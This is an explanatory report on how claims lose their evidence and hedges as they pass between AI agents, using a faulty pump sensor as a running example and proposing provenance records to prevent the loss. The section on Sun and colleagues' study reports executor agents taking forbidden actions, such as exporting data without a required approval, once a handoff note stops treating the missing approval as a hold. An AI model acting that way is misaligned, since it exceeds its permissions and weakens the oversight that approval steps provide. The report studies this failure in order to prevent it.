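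A model that drafts notes from what people say also has to detect when they are unsure. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) tested this on invented handovers. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.84 on plain admissions such as "I don't know his allergies", but only 0.41 on a wider group that included hedges, vague times and second-hand reports such as "Night nurse told me". The F1 score combines the share of relevant passages a model finds with the share of its finds that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

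The two experienced nurses who marked the transcripts hardly agreed on the wider group either. Their agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the test counted only passages that both had marked. The model's low score therefore reflects an unclear target as well as missed doubts. A plant could avoid much of the problem by questioning the technician as she makes the entry. If she logs "bearing noisy", the software can prompt her to say whether she heard it herself.

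### The pump note, written twice

In these hospitals, a nurse or doctor who has seen the patient can correct the draft. At the pump, the note goes straight from the summarising agent to the operator, so no one has a chance to add what it lacks. The original version was:

> Pump bearing worn.

The same records would support this one:

> Take a reading on the pump with the portable meter, held against the bearing housing, before deciding whether to swap. At 21:10, the one sensor on the housing read 9 millimetres per second, above the alarm limit of 7. The diagnosing agent inferred that the bearing is probably worn (0.70), with a faulty sensor (0.20) or other causes (0.10) as alternatives. No checks have been done, so there is no second reading and the sensor and cable have not been inspected. If the portable meter reads normal, keep the pump running and have the sensor inspected. If it also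 reads about 9 and that rules out a sensor fault, the probability of a worn bearing rises to 0.875, and the next step is to decide how soon to swap.

The action comes first because the operator has to do it tonight, and because the doctors in Chicago passed on tasks more reliably than knowledge. If the danger justifies an immediate swap, the first line should recommend that instead, but the lines about the evidence would stay the same.

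Without "Checks done: none", the operator couldn't tell whether nobody had checked the sensor or the agent had failed to mention a check. Naming the diagnosing agent keeps her from mistaking the diagnosis for a fitter's finding.

Software should copy the readings, times and probabilities from the records, as the Taiwanese hospitals did with vital signs, and leave only the wording to the model. The software can also store the same items as machine-readable fields for other agents.

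### What to put first and what to leave out

The longer note takes under a minute to read, but if a dozen other items had notes that long, the operator would have to read more than a thousand words at the start of her shift.

Shorter reports can be as useful as longer ones. In Bishop and colleagues' test, exhaustive reports that listed finished tasks and every known location were no more useful, by the formula, than short ones. The short reports saved 2.64 units of searching per token, compared with 1.56 for the exhaustive ones. Which kind a person would understand better is untested.

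A fixed structure can save time too. *From Emails to EMR* describes palliative care staff at a cancer centre who replaced free-form emails with I-PASS notes. In a survey, the staff estimated that a handoff took 1.7 minutes per patient, down from 3.0, and rated the new notes as more accurate and less repetitive. Most of them had wanted a change, so their answers may overstate the new system's benefits.

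For the pump, the opening screen could show just two sentences: "Check vibration with portable meter before any swap. Bearing probably worn (0.70), but single sensor, not inspected." One click would open the full note, and another would open the raw vibration signal, the agent's reasoning and the original log entries, which an analyst might need but the operator usually wouldn't. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a similar design in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, with different views of the same evidence for different readers, but they have not tested it with users.

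The links should lead to original readings or quotations, because the operator can't check a claim against another summary. Anything that could change a decision during the shift has to be on the opening screen, since a busy operator may never open the rest.

Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes that an agent that stops partway through a job hand over the original request, the full history, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for stopping. On a busy shift, the state of the equipment and the reason for stopping belong at the top, and the history can be linked. Xu's experiment offers little evidence for the design, because only three of 517 monitored runs ended in a handoff.

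Too many caveats can hide the one that matters. If every line ends with "AI-generated, please verify", the phrase doesn't help the operator tell doubtful claims from sound ones. She can't check them all, and will probably stop reading the phrase. "Single sensor, not inspected" is more useful because it applies to a specific claim and suggests a quick test.

A sensible rule is to show a caveat on the opening screen if it could change what the operator does before the next shift. The possible sensor fault therefore stays on that screen. The possibility that misalignment is causing the vibration can go behind the link, because she would start with the portable meter anyway. None of the hospital trials measured how many caveats a reader takes in. A plant could get a rough idea by asking operators, right after they read the note, which claims they think someone has checked.

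## How claims lose their support between AI agents

In larger systems, a diagnosis may pass through more agents before it reaches the operator. A planning agent might merge the pump note with notes on other equipment, and a scheduling agent might turn the result into a job list. Because each agent rewrites the text it receives, a well-written note can lose its support even when every agent is working normally and none is trying to mislead.

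Suppose the line about the pump starts as "Bearing probably worn (0.70), but single sensor, not inspected." It can lose its support in four ways:

| Kind of loss | The pump line afterwards |
|---|---|
| Omission | Bearing probably worn (0.70). |
| Stronger wording | Vibration confirms worn bearing. Single sensor, not inspected. |
| Caveat separated from its claim | Bearing probably worn (0.70), prepare swap. (Two pages later: some sensors not inspected.) |
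| Added detail that nobody observed | Bearing probably worn (0.70), noisy since the afternoon. Single sensor, not inspected. |

The operator will probably find the added detail hardest to catch. A template with a field for checks can expose an omission, but an invented noise looks like a second observation, independent of the sensor. If she believes it, she has a reason to skip the portable meter.

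### What disappears first

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented news article about library renovations through 100 relays of Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent received only the previous agent's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next. The researchers tracked 26 items of information and ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 items survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 relays. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50.

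Hedges had a half-life of one relay, while the facts they qualified often lasted much longer. Percentages and quotations had half-lives of one to three relays, and the name of the city survived in every run. Writing "0.70" next to "probably" may therefore not preserve the doubt about the pump for long if each agent is free to choose what to keep.

The evidence on hedges is thin, because the article contained only two. Ghafouri and Ferrara also invited each agent to select what to pass on, so an instruction that listed what to keep might have worked better. But the experiment does show that the last agent in a chain can't restore what earlier agents dropped, because it has nothing to restore it from. When the last agent was told to write for a human reader, the number of surviving items hardly changed. People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished than the originals,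 but remembered fewer facts.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that summaries and stored memories often drop the note that a claim is unverified, and that later checkers accept the claim more readily as a result.

### Rewording that changes how sure a claim sounds

An agent can keep every fact in a sentence and still make it sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. One radiologist had offered a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

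Paraphrasing changed the expressed certainty of 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences and 38% to 64% of the scientific ones, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the radiology sentences. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in radiology. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

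A larger model did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27.4% of the radiology sentences, hardly fewer than Haiku's 29.1%. Telling models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty helped somewhat, reducing the share of altered paraphrases of the scientific sentences from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but that balance is little use to an operator, who may still receive both overstated and understated diagnoses.

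These rates depend on judging which version sounds more certain. Human annotators agreed only weakly about this, although the judging model matched their average view better than a typical annotator did. In whole radiology reports, Belem and colleagues found changes in only 2% to 5% of sentences, using a measure they had not yet fully tested against human readers. A plant should therefore not expect two in five of its notes to come out stronger after five rewrites.

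Certainty can also fall. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to absolutely certain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so the hedged versions became firmer and the most assertive ones milder. This would also mislead the operator, because a doubtful diagnosis and a nearly certain one would sound much the same.

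Software that copies the 0.70 from the records could also copy "probably worn", so that no model can reword the doubt.

### When a condition is mentioned but no longer binding

A caveat can remain in a handoff note but no longer affect what anyone does. Suppose a plant forbids swapping a pump until someone has taken a second reading. After a few rewrites, the note might mention the missing reading only as something to follow up. An agent that received this note could correctly report that nobody had taken a second reading and still order the swap.

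Sun and colleagues separate these two things. Information is *semantically available* if the note still contains it. It is *operationally preserved* if it still determines what the next agent may do. They tested the difference in 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. The tasks were invented office jobs, such as exporting customer data or sending a document outside the company, and each had an unmet condition, usually a missing approval. An episode had three stages:

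1. A reviewer with the full record identified the unmet condition. It did so correctly in every episode.
2. A model wrote a handoff note. The researchers varied how it did this.
3. An executor, in a separate call to a model, chose an action. It received the task and the note but not the full policy.

The condition counted as binding if the note kept the action on hold until someone met the condition. It no longer counted if the note dropped the hold or turned it into a mere caveat or a check for later. The main results were:

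| How the note was produced | Condition no longer binding | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Condition carried over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated suggestions that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Duty to get approval left to a later agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Existing plan placed before the condition | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case introduced | 38.3% | 24.2% |
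| Compression that kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

The 97.2% figure (70 of 72 notes) measures loss over a whole series of compressions simulated in a single model response, not loss at one real handoff. Much of the loss came from omitting or weakening the unmet condition itself, which happened in 53 of the 72 notes. Only two notes kept the condition binding, so at least 17 others still stated it without making the action depend on it.

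In the last row, where the note had a fixed structure, compression did far less damage and no executor chose a forbidden action. This supports keeping conditions in their own fields and shortening only the text around them.

The rates of forbidden action partly reflect the executor's instructions, which were to treat the note as authoritative and not let caveats stop it from acting. In a later test, a more suspicious executor did better. The rates also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro in thinking mode did so in 58.3% of episodes.

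### Restoring the missing fields

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and put four fields back. For a pump that nobody may swap without a second reading, the fields might be:

- the stop: do not swap the pump yet;
- the unmet condition: nobody has taken a second reading;
- the person who can resolve it: the shift supervisor;
- the fallback: keep the pump running and take the reading.

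They ran each note through two executor setups, which gave 128 runs for each version:

| Version of the note | Executor recognised the block | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the unmet condition | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except the responsible person | 92.2% | 0% |
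| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

Whenever the repair restored the fallback, it also replaced the note's recommended action, and that change alone could have affected what the executor did. But forbidden actions also fell to zero when the researchers left out the fallback, so the new recommendation can't be the whole explanation.

The explicit stop had the largest effect. In a related test with freshly written notes, adding only the stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them to 73.4%. An agent that reads "nobody has taken a second reading" may not infer that it has to wait. "Check vibration with portable meter before any swap" is safer because it makes the swap conditional on the missing check.

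The researchers also left the damaged notes as they were and changed the executor's instructions instead. A mild prompt to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. This is a useful protection for a plant that can't fix its notes immediately, but the notes are still damaged, and the next agent or person to rely on them may not have the same prompt. A plant that checked only the final decisions would not notice the damage.

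It is less clear how far these results apply to a diagnosis. An approval is either missing or not, and a fixed rule determines what happens next. A probability of 0.70 has no such consequence until someone decides how high it must be before the plant replaces a pump. Once that threshold is set, the sender can tell the receiver to stop until a condition is met. Without a threshold, the doubt isn't tied to any action and is probably easier to overlook.

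### Chains that remove errors and facts together

Chains of agents can also correct mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it had more information than an agent that receives only a handoff note.

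The researchers split every answer into single claims and compared them with reference facts. They gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more unsupported or false claims. In the chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The scores can fall together because an agent can lower the hallucination score by deleting material, and some of what it deletes is true. The researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

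| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error survived | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| A true claim was distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

More than half of these changes were improvements. But if a pump note contains an accurate reading, an accurate warning about the sensor and an invented noise, an agent could remove all three and leave only "bearing probably worn". The note would then have no invented detail, but it would also give the operator no evidence to weigh.

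The improvement along the chain may reflect differences between the models as well as correction. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always wrote third, because each model's average score matches the average for its position to six decimal places.

A smaller comparison of six model orders helps to separate the two. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final hallucination scores of 0.326 and 0.338, lower than the 0.418 it averaged when it wrote first, so later agents probably benefited from the earlier answers. Chains that ended with Llama had the lowest hallucination scores, 0.263 and 0.271, but also the lowest accuracy, about 0.77 compared with 0.79 for those ending with GPT-5.3. A plant that picked its last agent by hallucination score alone would choose Llama and get less accurate answers.

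Other arrangements can make errors grow. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents read one another's answers over five rounds. Without safeguards, the measure of unsupported claims rose by about a third.

### How common are communication failures?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven agent systems into 14 types. About 32% of the failures arose between agents, but few of these were of the types closest to a claim losing its support. Agents withheld information in 0.85% of cases, ignored another agent's input in 1.9%, and failed to ask for clarification in 6.8%.

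The method behind these figures would probably miss many cases of lost grounds, so the problem may be larger than they suggest. "Pump bearing worn" looks like an ordinary message in a transcript, and a reader can see what is missing only by comparing it with what the sender knew. Sun and colleagues could make that comparison because they fixed the facts in advance. The survey also used older models, whose more obvious failures may have made up a larger share of the total.

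*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates in which several agents exchanged answers for more than one round and still ended up wrong. It found a failure to recover or accept a correction in 94.9% of the debates and a problem with how the group reached agreement in 83.4%. The first figure is high partly because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct it.

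Of the 500 successful debates used for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But agents stuck to a wrong framing of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. In the pump example, this would be like several agents discussing how badly the bearing had worn when they needed to find out whether the sensor worked.

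Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Letting agents look up documents made a much bigger difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining facts.

Agents in a debate can answer one another, but in a chain the earlier agent has often finished, so a later one has to notice for itself that the evidence is weak. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting chain in which the later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

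## Attaching a provenance record to each claim

When agents rewrite each other's notes, they drop the grounds for claims, and later readers can't recover them. One remedy is to store the grounds separately from the prose in a provenance record, a set of fields attached to a single claim. An agent can then shorten the note without changing the record.

### The fields of the record

Eight fields can hold everything the night operator was missing:

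| Field | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump bearing is worn |
| Source | Diagnosing agent |
| Evidence | 9 millimetres per second from the one sensor on the bearing housing, against an alarm limit of 7 |
| Inference | Wear explains the reading better than a sensor fault or another cause. An agent's judgement, not validated |
| Confidence | 0.70, with a faulty sensor at 0.20 and other causes at 0.10 |
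| Verification status | Unchecked. No second reading, sensor and cable not inspected |
| Time | Reading taken at 21:10. Review after any new reading |
| History | Monitoring agent to diagnosing agent to summarising agent to the 22:00 shift |

The evidence and inference fields together give the grounds for the claim. The source field stays the same as the claim moves along the chain, and each agent adds itself to the history field. If the source changed at each handoff, the summarising agent would appear as the source of a diagnosis it had only repeated.

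The 21:10 reading is a separate claim with its own weaknesses, so it needs its own record. The evidence field of the diagnosis should contain the identifier of that record as well as the number 9. If the sensor turns out to be faulty, software can follow the identifiers to every claim that relied on its readings.

The record can sit behind the link in the operator's note, so she doesn't have to read eight fields for each line.

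### Entities, activities and agents

Plants don't have to invent a format for the whole record. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's model, already covers origins and history. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains its three basic terms:

- An *entity* is a thing of any kind, such as a document, a chart or a sensor reading.
- An *activity* creates entities or changes them, often using other entities to do so.
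- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the night operator is an agent too.

Fixed relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity *used* one entity and *generated* another, the second entity *was derived from* the first, and an agent *was associated with* the activity. At the pump, diagnosing used the 21:10 reading and generated the diagnosis, and summarising used the diagnosis and generated the note. The note therefore derives from the diagnosis, which derives from the reading.

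In the primer's example, a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She retrieves the chart's provenance and learns that Derek, an employee of a chart company, took a government data set, combined the data by region, and drew the chart. Betty now knows which steps could have introduced an error and whom to ask about them, but she still has to find out whether the chart is wrong.

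PROV treats each revision of a document as a new entity linked to the old one, which helps investigators trace where a claim lost its expression of doubt. If a planning agent rewrites "bearing probably worn" as "bearing worn", an investigator can compare the two versions and find the step at which "probably" disappeared.

PROV can record that the diagnosing agent used the reading, but not whether the reading supports the diagnosis. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, lists "support" and "contradict" as relations that PROV doesn't directly express. To establish either one, someone has to compare the evidence with the claim; a record of who used what isn't enough. PROV allows extra attributes on any entity, so a plant could use them to record confidence and verification status.

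### Recording what AI agents do

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It represents an AI agent as one kind of PROV agent, each tool run and language model call as an activity, and the prompt and response as entities. The record of a model call also includes the model's name, provider and settings.

Software records the agent's work, so the agent doesn't have to describe it. To set this up, a developer adds one line above the code of each tool and wraps the language model in a small program. Whenever a tool runs, the software stores its inputs, its outputs and details such as the computer it ran on. If the tool calls a model, the software also stores the prompt and response and links them to that run.

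Souza and colleagues applied this to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a simulation predicts the results of several settings for the next layer, and another program scores them. An agent running on GPT-4o then picks a setting. Because each choice feeds into the next, one mistake could spread through the rest of the print. An engineer who notices a bad decision can trace it back through the model's response, the scores and the simulation to the sensor data, and then forward to the layers it affected.

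The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team ran its queries on an imitation of the process. The team showed that the queries work, but not how often they would help an engineer find the true cause. Its software also stored only the agent's identifier and name. A plant would also want the version, because an update can change how well an agent is calibrated.

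Automatic capture of this kind can fill in some fields of the pump record much better than others:

| Field | Can software fill it in from logs? |
|---|---|
| Claim | Yes, by copying the sender's wording |
| Source | Yes |
| Evidence | Partly. Logs show what data the agent received, but not what it relied on |
| Inference | No. The sender has to state it |
| Confidence | Only by copying the sender's figure |
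| Verification status | Partly. Logs show only the checks that someone recorded |
| Time | Yes |
| History | Yes, if every agent in the chain runs on software that keeps logs |

A stored response may include the model's reasons, but a model can give reasons that played no part in its answer. If the software finds no record of verification, it should write "no check logged", since a technician may have taken a meter reading without recording it. The claim's history will have a gap wherever another company's agent did part of the work and returned only its output.

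### Memory that keeps its sources

Many agents store what they learn for use in later jobs, usually as short summaries. The writer of a summary has to decide what to keep without knowing what the next question will be. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, give the example of a severe peanut allergy that a summary reduces to "dietary preferences". An agent that has only the summary can't tell whether a snack is safe.

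Their system, TierMem, also stores the full original conversation in pages that nobody can alter, and it links each summary to the pages behind it. A small model called a router decides whether the summaries are enough to answer each question. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages first and searches more widely only if those aren't enough either.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations:

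| What the system consulted | Accuracy | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.755 | 260 |
| Original pages every time | 0.873 | 7,398 |
| Summaries, then pages if needed | 0.851 | 3,980 |

The paper's reported 54.1% saving over the original pages excludes the tokens that the router processes. Including them lowers the saving to about 46%. On LongMemEval, a second set of questions, the system recovered a little over half the accuracy that summaries lose, compared with about 80% on LoCoMo.

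The links contributed to this result. When the researchers removed them and let the system search all the pages by keyword, accuracy on the questions that needed the pages fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. A link from a note to the raw vibration signal would similarly help an operator, who wouldn't have to search a day of logs for it.

The weak point is the router, which sent only 71.7% of the hard questions to the original pages and left the rest to be answered from summaries that lacked the necessary detail. An agent at the pump could likewise rely on a summary that mentioned the sensor but not that nobody had inspected it. A plant could require the agent to open the original record for every safety question.

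*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMIR, a memory system that stores three kinds of item separately: passages copied word for word from the original, search cues such as names and dates, and claims. Every claim must link to at least one copied passage. A search can return any kind of item, but the system passes a passage or cue to the answering model only as part of the claim it belongs to. The system instructs the model to reply "insufficient evidence" if the selected claims aren't enough to answer the question.

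On a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, and the best rival averaged 40.7. On questions about contradictory information, the scores were 32.3 and 20.6. In one case, the memory contained both a plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM, and the system based its answer on the change and kept the earlier plan only as background. A system that stores pump readings would likewise need to base its answer on the new portable reading and keep the old sensor reading only as background.

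MEMIR did less well on questions that required combining several claims. On those questions in LoCoMo, it scored 70.2 with GPT-4.1-mini, behind four rival systems, the best of which scored 74.8. MEMIR also helped smaller models less. With Qwen3-14B, the score for contradictory information fell from 32.3 to 21.2, so a plant that runs small models on its own computers is unlikely to match the published results.

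Requiring a link for every claim guarantees that a passage exists, but not that it supports the claim. The language model that writes the claims could link "bearing worn" to the 21:10 reading as easily as it could link "vibration above limit". A reader who follows the link can at least see that the reading is the only evidence given.

### Passing unsupported claims through five models

Jin and Zhu tested memory, which the same system writes and reads. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a record helps when a claim passes between agents. From FEVER, a collection for training fact-checkers, they used only claims labelled "not enough info", meaning that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts them. Each claim passed through five agents in turn. Every agent started with a fresh context and had to write "a concise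 verified summary" for the next one, although none received new evidence.

The agents ran on five small open models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B. Some chains used the same model in all five positions. In the mixed chain, the models were always in the order listed here. The researchers ran every chain three times with different random seeds.

The study also compared two ways of passing on the claim. In the first, each agent received only the previous agent's text and wrote plain text. In the second, each agent received a record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return the same fields in a fixed format.

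Another language model compared each output with the original claim in both directions. If each implied the other, they counted as equivalent. If only the output implied the original, the agent had added something, and if only the original implied the output, it had lost something. After the fifth agent, the results were:

| Output compared with the original claim | Same model, text | Same model, record | Mixed models, text | Mixed models, record |
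|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Added information | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Lost information | 3.9% | 0.04% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Neither kept nor contradicted it | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |

In the plain-text version of the mixed chain, the largest drop came at the fourth agent, Mistral, where the share of equivalent outputs fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. Three other agents had already rewritten the text Mistral received, so the drop can't be attributed to Mistral alone. For the same reason, and because it tested only one order of models, the experiment doesn't show that mixing models is worse than using one.

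Some of the changes in the plain-text chains may have been improvements. A claim that can't be settled from Wikipedia can still be false, and a model that correctly rejected it would count as contradicting the original. The word "verified" in the instructions may also have encouraged agents to correct or elaborate. Even so, more than a quarter of the final outputs in the mixed chain contained added information. In a handoff note, the addition could be an invented report of noise from the bearing.

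### Did the record or the copying help?

The rise from 31.3% to 95.7% is weaker evidence for provenance records than it appears, because the two groups of agents were doing different tasks. One group wrote summaries, while the other filled in a form that already contained the claim. Copying the claim is the easiest way to fill in the claim field, and it also raises the score.

The results suggest that the agents passed the claims on without rewording them. Over the first three stages of the mixed chain, every output in the record condition was equivalent to the original, and the average difference in meaning was 0.000 on the researchers' scale. Rewording would almost certainly have produced some measurable difference.

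To separate the effects, Cao and Dou could have run one chain with a form containing only the claim, and another with plain text ending in a sentence such as "no evidence supports or contradicts this". If the claim-only form did as well as the full record, the benefit would come from the format. They did not test the parts separately and list this as future work.

Copying is the right behavior when a diagnosis only has to reach the operator unchanged, though ordinary software can do that perfectly. It is harder to combine the pump diagnosis with a dozen other items and decide what should come first. The experiment didn't test this, or whether agents with a record treated unsupported claims more cautiously.

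The record itself survived less well than the claim. An output passed only if it met five conditions: a valid format with a claim in it, the same support status, the same source, the same evidence, and a correct history. In the mixed chain, the share of outputs that passed at each stage was:

| Stage | Model | Record preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen | 100% |
| 2 | Gemma | 100% |
| 3 | Llama | 99.67% |
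| 4 | Mistral | 64.60% |
| 5 | Granite | 99.93% |

The last figure could give the impression that nearly every record reached the end intact. But the researchers scored each agent only against the fields it had received, as they point out themselves. An agent that receives a damaged record and copies it exactly gets full marks. If failures at different stages are independent, the chance that a record survives the whole chain is

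1 × 1 × 0.9967 × 0.6460 × 0.9993 ≈ 0.643

or about 64%. The assumption of independence hardly matters here, because nearly all the failures happened at one stage. If no claim failed twice, 64.2% of the records would survive. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 64.6% would.

For the chains that used one model throughout, the average rates ranged from 84.3% to 93.6% per stage, and their product is about 60%. This estimate is much less certain, since by the same reasoning the true figure could be anywhere between 52% and 84%. It is probably towards the upper end if one or two of the five models caused most of the failures.

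At the fourth stage of the mixed chain, 95.8% of the claims kept their meaning but only 64.6% kept a complete record. An operator could therefore receive a correctly worded diagnosis without its evidence, as at the start of the pump example. Some of the failures may have been trivial, since a wrong entry in the history counted as much as lost evidence.

The sensible precaution is to have software, rather than a language model, store the record, give it an identifier and attach it to whatever text the agent writes. The agent could read the record and propose changes, but it could not drop a field by failing to copy it.

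### What a record cannot do

A complete record can describe a false claim. Every field in the pump's record could be accurate and the bearing could still be sound, since the record includes a 0.30 probability of other explanations. Cao and Dou acknowledge that their framework does not verify claims or stop unsupported ones from being passed on.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) separates four questions that a system may confuse when it stores a claim. For the pump, they would be:

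- Is the diagnosis in the plant's current records?
- Did the diagnosing agent really write it?
- Does the evidence linked to it meet the plant's standard for acting?
- Is it labelled as an observation, a report or a hypothesis?

A digital signature can prove that the diagnosing agent wrote "bearing worn", but not that the agent was right. The paper also warns that including a claim in the current records doesn't establish that it is true or still valid, and that the label doesn't certify it as correct.

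Fields that the sender fills in are only as reliable as the sender. An agent may list evidence it never used, or write "checked" after only rereading its own work. Labelling tools by class, as Romanchuk and Bondar propose, helps with evidence that comes from a tool, but the agent still decides what to conclude from it. A plant can protect the verification field by accepting only "unchecked" or an entry that links to the check itself, such as a reading from the portable meter or a fitter's work order. It can also display fields filled from logs separately from those the sender wrote.

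Eight completed fields may make a weak claim look stronger than it is. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations had this effect on the people they tested. This is another reason to keep "single sensor, not inspected" in the visible part of the note.

### When the sensor proves faulty

Suppose the operator swaps the pump and logs "pump swapped, bearing worn". The next day, a fitter finds a loose cable on the vibration sensor. By then, a scheduling agent has ordered a new bearing, and another agent has used the log entry as a past case in diagnosing a different pump. Somebody has to find everything that relied on the diagnosis and decide what is still valid.

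PROV's term for withdrawing an entity is *invalidation*. LinkML's reference page *Class* defines it as the start of an entity's "destruction, cessation, or expiry", after which the entity is no longer available for use. But invalidating the reading does not automatically affect the diagnosis derived from it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* argues that AI agents need a stronger form of invalidation.

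Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that keeps a provenance record for each belief by storing the reasons for it. Each reason has two lists, and it holds only while the program accepts everything on the first list and nothing on the second. For "the bearing is worn", the first list would contain "the sensor read 9 at 21:10", and the second "the sensor is faulty".

Once the fitter reports the loose cable, the program accepts "the sensor is faulty", which invalidates the reason for believing "the bearing is worn". If that belief has no other valid reason, the program stops accepting it and checks the beliefs that depended on it. It keeps a record of the rejected beliefs and their reasons, so it can restore them without repeating the work if the fitter turns out to have inspected the wrong sensor. It also rejects circular support, in which two beliefs are the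 only reasons for each other.

A plant could apply the same method to its provenance records:

1. Mark the 21:10 reading as unreliable, but don't delete it.
2. Find every record that lists the reading as evidence, then every record that relies on one of those.
3. Recalculate the confidence of any claim that has other evidence, leaving the reading out.
4. Reopen any claim that has no other evidence.
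5. Tell everyone who received or acted on an affected claim.

Doyle's program either accepts a belief or doesn't, which is too crude for step 3. Suppose the program with the microphone, which flags 80% of worn bearings and 20% of sound ones, had flagged the pump and raised the probability of wear to 0.90. If one in ten pumps of this type has a worn bearing at any given time, the flag alone gives

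(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The diagnosis still has a valid reason, so Doyle's program would continue to accept it. But an operator who would swap a pump at 0.90 might well leave it running at 0.31.

Reopening a claim is different from rejecting it. If the sensor is faulty, its alarm is not evidence about the bearing, which might be worn anyway. A normal reading from the portable meter would be evidence that the bearing is sound. The operator's log entry also has to be split, because the pump swap happened whether or not the bearing was worn. Staff can cancel the order for a new bearing, but they can't undo the swap, so someone should inspect the removed pump before sending it for repair.

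Some claims are correct when made but later go out of date. A reading taken at 21:10 is poor evidence about the pump at 05:00, and an inspection of the sensor is weak evidence of its condition after someone has replaced the cable. The time field can therefore include an expiry condition, such as the next reading or the next work on the equipment. When the condition is met, software should mark the claim as due for review but keep it on file, because it may still help show a pattern of faults.

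*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting such changes directly to actions. Each premise behind a decision would be marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. Software would block an important action until every premise it depends on is committed, unless an expert overrides the block and the software logs the risk. If the fitter's report arrived before the swap, "the vibration sensor works" would become contested and the software would block the swap.

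The paper presents an argument but no experiments, and its rule could be awkward to apply at a plant. A diagnosis with 0.70 confidence might never qualify as committed, even when it is reason enough to swap a dangerous pump. Operators who had to override the block every night would soon do it without thinking. A plant would need to set the standard for each premise according to what is at stake.

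Tracing also works only for claims that have records. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes revising agents' beliefs as an open problem, partly because agents store information in many forms, only some of which are explicit statements. An agent halfway through planning the week's repairs may have "pump bearing worn" in its context. Correcting the database won't change that text, so the software has to send the agent the correction or restart its job.

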